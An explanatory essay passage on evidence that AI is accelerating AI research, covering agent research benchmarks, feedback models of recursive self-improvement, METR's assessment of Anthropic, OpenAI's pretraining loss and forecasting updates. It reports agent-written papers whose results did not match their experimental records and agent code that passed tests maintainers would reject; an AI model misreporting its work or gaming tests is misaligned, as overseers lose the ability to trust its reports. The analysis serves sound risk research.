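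*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) kept a numeric score but made the agents find their own methods. It took five papers that had won recognition at leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the evaluation. An agent running on GPT-5 then had up to 24 hours on one graphics chip to beat the older methods. It tried each problem three times and succeeded in one of the 15 runs, in which it also beat the original paper's solution. On average it completed 26.5% of the parts of each problem. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could occasionally do and what they did reliably.

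An agent that succeeds only occasionally can still be valuable if a computer can identify its successes. If every run had an independent 1-in-15 chance of success, 34 runs would give about a 90% chance of at least one success and cost at most $680 in model fees, at up to $20 per run. But the 1-in-15 estimate comes from only 15 runs, so the real success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%, and some problems may be much easier than others. Without an automatic score, somebody would have to read all 34 results to find a good one, which could take longer than doing the research themselves.

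A team writing in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology tested agents on research without such a score. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Because the papers were unpublished, the answers were not in the models' training data or on the internet. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer the questions and write papers. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

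The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to see what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of running better experiments. Both runs used less than half of their budget for model use.

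Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that some members are known for a particular position in the self-improvement debate, which could have influenced the study. The team recruited collaborators with other views, and some of them disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on an early idea. Some failures, such as leaving money unspent, may come more from the harness than the model.

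A larger study reached a similar result on a much lower budget. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 117 computer science papers using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave the Claude papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading conference. The Claude average fell by 0.85 when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Reported results did not match the experimental records in 31% of the Claude papers, 5% of the GPT-5.4 papers and 77% of the Kimi papers. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. The project cost about $1,000, or $9 per paper, so it doesn't show what the same models could do with a serious research budget.

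Newer models do better than earlier ones on tasks with a numeric score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked agents to speed up the NanoGPT training code. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements.

The evidence is less clear for open-ended research. The papers by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still had serious flaws, but companies have since released stronger models. The team behind the six-day experiment plans to repeat it with new models. Until someone does, the two rejections are weak evidence about what the best current agents can do.

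### From one task to a company's output

Suppose a company's research project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days instead of 50, and the whole project takes 55. The company then works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the company would work only twice as fast.

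In general, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

This formula, called Amdahl's law, assumes the company needs the same mix of work as before. But the company might choose projects that need more coding and less waiting, and so gain more than the formula predicts.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements in training. If two processes each use half of the computation in a training run, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole run only 1.8 times as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues therefore expect that AI could produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until agents have used up the gains from the parts they can improve (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,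 2026).

### When would acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers, more computing power or growth in any other outside input. Their condition uses algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same capability. In its simplest form, the condition is

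(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

The return to research, which Ho and Whitfill call *r*, measures how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1.

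Capability is measured here on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Judging from past models, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If one extra point of capability raises research effort by 15%, and efficiency then also rises by about 15%, the result is roughly one more point, so each point leads to the next. If research effort rises by more than 15% per point, progress accelerates by itself.

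Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is at most about 9% per point of capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. At 9%, each point of capability would lead to a little under 0.6 of a further point. This feedback would not sustain itself, but it would more than double the eventual effect of an outside improvement.

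This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It averages over all 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if research effort still tripled each year. But research effort may have grown faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a note about the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (2026) call its estimates very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

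Scarce computing power could weaken the feedback. Suppose each idea takes 100 processor-hours to test and a company has 10,000 processor-hours a week. It can test only 100 ideas a week, whether its agents propose 200 or 20,000. Better agents can still help by choosing more promising ideas or designing tests that need less computing power.

Nobody knows how strongly computing power limits AI-driven self-improvement. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

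The size of training runs could also be a bottleneck. If the most valuable algorithms pay off only in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers, a company that cannot build larger computers will get less from them. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI system with a fixed amount of computing power might look for different algorithms that make better use of small runs.

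### What a small experiment can measure

Small agent experiments can provide more evidence about the effect of AI capability on research effort than about the other two factors in the condition. Whitfill and Cunningham consider the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model, so even rough measurements would help.

An experiment with a single model cannot measure how much research output changes with each extra point of capability. Researchers would need to give weaker and stronger models the same research problems and budgets, then compare the results. They would also need to know how much research people would produce for the same money.

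In an experiment with the NanoGPT code, METR estimated that a human contributor needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to make the training 1% faster. It then looked for the budget at which people become better value than an agent. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 this was zero, because neither made any real progress. The highest figure for any model was about $3,000, which would buy a speed-up of a little over 1% from people. The newer models were therefore better at this task, but their contribution was still small.

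The human cost is a rough estimate based mainly on interviews with two contributors. The result also covers a single problem, much smaller than frontier training. If a company had already trained its model on this public contest, the result would overstate how well the agent does on new problems.

The costs also hint at the computing bottleneck, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At 80%, eliminating the cost of the agent's thinking would reduce the total by only a fifth. METR believes its agents ran experiments wastefully, so a better harness could lower this share.

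A more direct test of the bottleneck would be to give agents different combinations of thinking time and computing for experiments. If doubling the thinking time increased progress only when the computing also doubled, that would be evidence that computing tightly limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as a cheaper alternative to an experiment with human teams. It would not show whether larger training runs also need larger experiments.

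### Why small results can understate what is possible

Any small experiment is limited by the model it uses, and models improve quickly. METR's agents made no real gains with GPT-5 and modest ones with GPT-5.5, and the Self-Taught Optimizer made its improvers worse with GPT-3.5 but better with GPT-4. A failure with an old model is therefore poor evidence that a method cannot work.

The models being improved can also be too weak for the best ideas to work. In Anthropic's experiment, approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models lacked the necessary abilities. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think such ideas might work on more capable models, and that agents experimenting directly on large models might find better methods than they could find on small ones.

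Larger budgets are a less convincing reason to expect more improvement. In METR's experiment, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending more on the same agents and the same code would probably have achieved little, but spreading the money over many neglected problems might achieve much more, because each problem has its own easy improvements.

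METR's agents also worked alone, whereas researchers at AI companies work with agents. A researcher could stop an agent from pursuing a bad idea, or tell it to continue with a good one it was about to drop. A researcher and an agent together might outperform either one alone, but METR has not measured this on the NanoGPT code.

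## What do measurements inside AI companies add?

Researchers at AI companies already use agents to develop frontier models, so a company's records can show the combined effect of people and agents, which small experiments leave out. Until late 2026, outsiders had little more than the companies' own accounts of those records. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on internal data, and OpenAI published measurements of how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Progress has sped up sharply in both sets of data.

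### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team did about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

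The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

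The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because an agent can pass a clear test without doing useful work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

The confidence interval also covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

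One open choice is the shape of the trend. Suppose Anthropic's scores had kept rising by 15 points a year, but one unusually large model added a further 10 points at once. That year's gain would be 25 points, about 1.7 times the earlier pace, but the next year's would return to 15. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single such jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models are not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, so dprkay suspects that they are versions of those models, in which case they would add little independent evidence.

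Outsiders can redraw the graph but can't repeat the assessment, because they can't see all the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

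### What else changed at Anthropic?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the pace first rose.

If the 80% refers to the extra speed, AI's contribution is smaller than the headline figure of 1.9. The extra speed is 0.9 times the earlier pace, and AI supplies 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI multiplies it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates, assuming AI contributed nothing in the baseline period.

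| Current pace (baseline = 1) | Pace without AI | AI multiplies the pace by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, with all developers' models | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9, main estimate | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9, highest estimate | 1.38 | 2.1 |

The 80% itself is open to dispute. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's capability scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case coding agents need not have caused the acceleration.

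Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that even the 2024 acceleration is hard to attribute to any one cause, because several changes came within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer questions. Three of Epoch's four measures showed an acceleration. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for those conditions.

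A delayed benefit from reinforcement learning would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. This explanation is also partly compatible with METR's, since METR thinks AI was not the only cause in late 2025. The two explanations differ on why the pace has stayed high since then. METR may have good evidence on this, but Anthropic redacted it.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

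OpenAI's record measures something narrower. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token of a text it has not seen, its loss over *n* tokens is

loss = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is *e* to the power of this loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

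Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these data. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. It fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the change and 0.12 in the nine months after it.

The ratio is large partly because the baseline is slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a larger model.

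OpenAI's models improved greatly during those slow years, mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't mean that the pace of AI progress changed sevenfold, and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of 1.9.

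The fit also uses at most 13 models to estimate a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up. Without a correction, this would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The new tokenizer could not cause a break in 2026 by itself, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

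Even if the acceleration is real, human researchers may have caused most of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. By then the company also had spare computing power for larger runs. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas an acceleration caused by AI research should continue. Nine months of data are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

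### Surveys and counts of code

More direct measures of AI's role mostly count activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its measures into inputs (such as agent use), the research process, and outputs (such as lines of code, experiments and the company's own capability index). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. This doesn't make OpenAI's research four times as fast, because agents may run experiments that would not have been worth a person's time.

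In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the equivalent figure is eight times as much code per engineer per day. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The size of the overstatement depends on what else research requires. If a 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times the code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This conclusion assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

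In surveys, staff estimate the gain itself, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may do more low-value tasks when those tasks become quick. METR also gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

A controlled experiment would avoid this reliance on self-assessment. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a second experiment. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably missed people who benefit most. Some participants ran several agents at once, which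 made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

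Anthropic's staff later reported larger productivity gains, and readers disagree about what the figures mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold figure from one survey to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author considers a gain that large very unlikely.

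### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

These measurements matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

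In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident of this because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two times the earlier pace. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

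METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

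Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. The August statement compares the speed of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares current progress with past progress. On METR's main estimate, progress is 1.9 times as fast as in the past, but research may be only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore be close to the threshold in its policy even if AI itself speeds up research by much less than a factor of two.

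The policy's baseline is also stricter than METR's, because it uses the fastest sustained rate rather than the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20% above that average, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Any help from AI in 2025 raised the baseline, so correcting for it would raise the estimate. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 even before these adjustments, so the public data cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The case that it has depends largely on how much weight a reader gives to METR's judgment of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

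### Company-wide speed without a mechanism

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, there is no need to extrapolate from a small task to a whole company, which is the weakest part of the inference from experiments such as AIDE². But the doubling doesn't show how AI contributed, because agents may write code sooner, choose better experiments, or create tasks for reinforcement learning, and any of these could raise the capability index by the same amount. To find out what caused an improvement in AIDE², Weco can remove one rewrite and test the agent again, or repeat the whole run, whereas Anthropic cannot repeat the year after October 2025 without Claude.

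Cotra tries to infer the productivity of the company's researchers from the company's speed. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

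This calculation is sensitive to the assumed importance of labour. If research output instead grows with labour to the power 2/3, the range of four to nine falls to about three to five. The staff reports only weakly support the higher figure, given the trouble METR has had with such surveys.

A doubled pace is not evidence of compounding either, because a fixed speedup from AI would make capability scores follow a steeper straight line. nostalgebraist sees roughly this pattern in Anthropic's public scores since late 2025. Cotra argues that even a steady faster pace requires increasing help from AI, because the company uses up easy ideas sooner while its human workforce grows no faster than before. But the line would look the same if AI's help and the difficulty of research both stayed constant. Anthropic could test whether AI's help is growing by giving similar teams older and newer models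 and comparing their research, although few researchers may agree to work with the older one.

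## How far should a published result move a forecast?

Forecasts of self-improving AI combine answers to three questions:

- **Timing:** when will AI be able to do most AI research?
- **Feedback:** once it can, will progress keep accelerating without more computing power?
- **Speed:** if it does, how many years of progress will fit into one?

A benchmark gain is some evidence about timing, because it shows what agents can already do. The feedback forecast requires evidence that AI's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements, and a same-start test can provide this for a small task. The speed forecast depends mostly on things that small experiments leave out, such as how long a company takes to train a frontier model and how far algorithms can improve.

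Two forecasters can start with the same overall probability and still need to update differently on the same result. Suppose both give a 20% chance of self-sustaining acceleration by 2029. The first is 80% sure that AI will do most AI research by then, but sees a 25% chance that this would make acceleration self-sustaining. The second gives 25% to AI doing most of the research and 80% to self-sustaining acceleration if it does. If a new result doubles the odds that AI will do most AI research by 2029, the first forecaster's overall probability rises to 22% and the second's to 32%.

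People also forecast different end points. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, ranging from the development of an AI system with particular capabilities to the death of every human. A date for one can't be compared directly with a date for another.

### Updating in odds

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a result:

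new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that feedback will sustain acceleration. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
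|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loop raises an agent's benchmark score | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 22% |
| A same-start test with few runs is inconclusive | 87% | 91% | 0.95 | 19% |
| A same-start test succeeds, and so does a replication | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

The benchmark gain has little effect on the forecast because the forecaster expected it whether or not the hypothesis is true. A finding that no loop could raise a score would have a larger effect. It has a probability of 5% if the hypothesis is true and 15% if it is false, so it would lower the forecast to about 8%.

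The inconclusive test also has little effect on the forecast, because a test with only a few runs per improver will usually be inconclusive whether or not the later improver is better.

A replicated success moves the forecast a long way only because the forecaster gave it a 10% chance of happening if the hypothesis was false. That figure is open to dispute, because an improver can get better at a small task even if its gains soon run out, and the Self-Taught Optimizer had already produced a better improver with GPT-4 in 2023. A forecaster who puts the figure at 30% should move the forecast only to 33%.

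Under the rule, a forecaster who would raise the forecast after a success must also lower it after a failure. With the table's numbers, there is a 20% chance of a replicated success, which would raise the forecast to 60%, and an 80% chance of no replicated success, which would lower it to 10%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 20%, which was the original forecast.

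Conditional forecasts let us calculate how much weight people give to a result before it happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, for a result well beyond those of most small experiments on self-improving agents.

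### When ten results are worth little more than one

If the ten most recent papers all report ordinary benchmark gains, multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.85 for each paper would raise the forecast from 20% to 43%. This calculation is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true.

Published results on self-improving agents are rarely independent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine all used the Polyglot benchmark, and the later systems borrowed ideas from the earlier ones. A new language model can also raise the scores of many self-improvement loops at once. Once one loop has worked with a given model and benchmark, another success is almost certain whether or not AI self-improvement will eventually sustain accelerating progress, so it should move a forecast very little.

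The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how probable each later result is, given the earlier ones. Suppose that after the first gain, each further gain has a probability of 98% if the hypothesis is true and 97% if it is false. Ten gains then raise the forecast from 20% to only about 23%. A success with a different model, on a different kind of research and by an unconnected team would count for more, because it is harder to predict from the earlier results.

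Opinions can depend on one another in the same way. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, but most were reacting to the same METR assessment of Anthropic. Someone who has already accounted for that assessment should not raise the forecast again for each commentator who found it persuasive.

### Successes that appear without the failures

Readers usually see only the results that teams chose to publish. Suppose 20 groups each run a same-start test, none of their improvers has really improved, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one success is

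1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the groups can also choose among several benchmarks after seeing the scores, the false-positive rate will be higher. If it were 10%, the probability of at least one success would be 88%.

Selective publication can remove most of a result's value as evidence. Suppose a test succeeds 60% of the time if the feedback hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. One success in a test that a group announced in advance has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises a 20% forecast to 75%. But if 20 groups ran the test and a reader learns only that at least one succeeded, the ratio is about 1/0.64, or 1.6, and the forecast rises to only 28%, even though the published paper could look identical.

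Knowing how many groups failed would resolve much of this uncertainty. With these numbers, about 12 of the 20 groups should succeed if the hypothesis is true and about one if it is false. Only one success in 20 known attempts would therefore be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Nobody knows how many tests of self-improving agents went unpublished. Chen and colleagues found that 23 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver included a comparison related to that claim, and that the comparisons usually favoured the new method. Only four of the 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. We would expect mostly favourable results if the methods worked, but also if teams didn't publish the ones that failed. Weco did publish its inconclusive test of a discovered agent as the improver, so publication is not limited to successes.

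### Why a flawed success is not a failure

Suppose a paper reports that a later improver did better than an earlier one, but the later one started from a better agent. That result might be 90% likely if the improver had really got better and 80% likely if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the result is weak evidence for a better improver. The difference in starting agents brings the ratio closer to 1, which weakens the evidence without turning it into evidence against a better improver.

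A reader who raised a forecast from 20% to 60% because of that paper should still move most of the way back after learning about the flaw. This drop corrects an update that was too large and is not itself evidence against self-improvement. The forecast should fall below 20% only if the flawed success was more likely in a world without self-improvement than in one with it.

A shortage of good evidence can count against the claim that improvers can get better if good tests are easy and many teams have a reason to run them. If 50 well-funded teams had all published weak comparisons when clean ones were cheap, we might suspect that the clean ones had failed. In practice, the tests are often expensive and few teams have tried them, so the shortage is weak evidence about whether improvers can get better.

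### What company data make redundant

A small result moves a forecast less when the forecaster already has a direct measurement of the same thing. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that agents are speeding up research at leading AI companies. If a small experiment in which an agent improves some training code has a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises the forecast to 67%. If company records had already raised the forecast to 98%, the same experiment would raise it only to 99%.

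METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled reduces how far many ordinary agent results should move a forecast. The reduction is smaller for readers who don't trust the estimate because METR could not publish most of its best evidence. They may learn more from a small experiment that anyone can repeat.

The feedback forecast is different. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update towards earlier automation but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the feedback into three stages:

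1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort makes AI more capable.

Davidson now considers the first stage much stronger than before, because research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown a great deal while capabilities rose by about two years' worth of normal progress. The evidence on the second stage is weaker. Progress sped up even though training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that scarce compute will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

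The forecast for the third stage rises a little, since some of the faster progress seems to have had causes other than AI. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise it more, because the company must then have got more progress from the same effort, unless hiring or computing for experiments also grew faster.

Small experiments can still inform the second stage, for example by giving agents more time to think but no more compute to run experiments. They can also test whether a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point, something a company's overall rate of progress can't reveal.

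Small-scale experiments are less useful for judging algorithms that help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that they do, but probably not by much. If companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, their computing power grows little between measurements, so growth in scale can explain little of the progress they measure. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure it and asks them to publish the data. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also calls for publication, because AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions.

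### Three ways to read the same results

One way to read small experiments is as existence proofs on a rising trend. A single sound success shows that something is possible, while a failure may show only that the model was too weak. Mathematics is the best precedent. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, people objected that a model's first solutions to open problems might already be in the literature, and then AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A forecaster who dismissed each early result for its flaws would have missed the trend.

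This is a good argument for taking small results seriously as evidence about timing, although we remember the example of mathematics partly because AI did so well at it. The argument gives less support to the feedback forecast. The models improved mainly because companies built better ones, so a rising score doesn't show that the agents' own discoveries caused the rise.

A sceptic can reply that the results come from ordinary search. A capable model that makes many attempts and keeps the best will find improvements in any code with a reliable score, even if the improver never changes. Simple sampling methods that match elaborate loops support this reading. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, especially coding and mathematics, which is another reason to expect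 such gains. These gains don't show that the models are getting better at other things self-improvement would need, such as choosing which questions to study.

If the sceptic is right, benchmark gains should barely move the feedback forecast. They could still move the timing forecast if search can do a large part of AI research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that it can. Pretraining loss on unseen text is easy to measure, and better learning algorithms tend to help with many tasks. For example, researchers developed the Transformer for translation, but it also works for generating images.

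Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a good measure and finding data for it. Patel's answer relies partly on a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, both of which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. This shows that much of the work on pretraining data is machine-learning research, but not that agents can choose the right measures for themselves.

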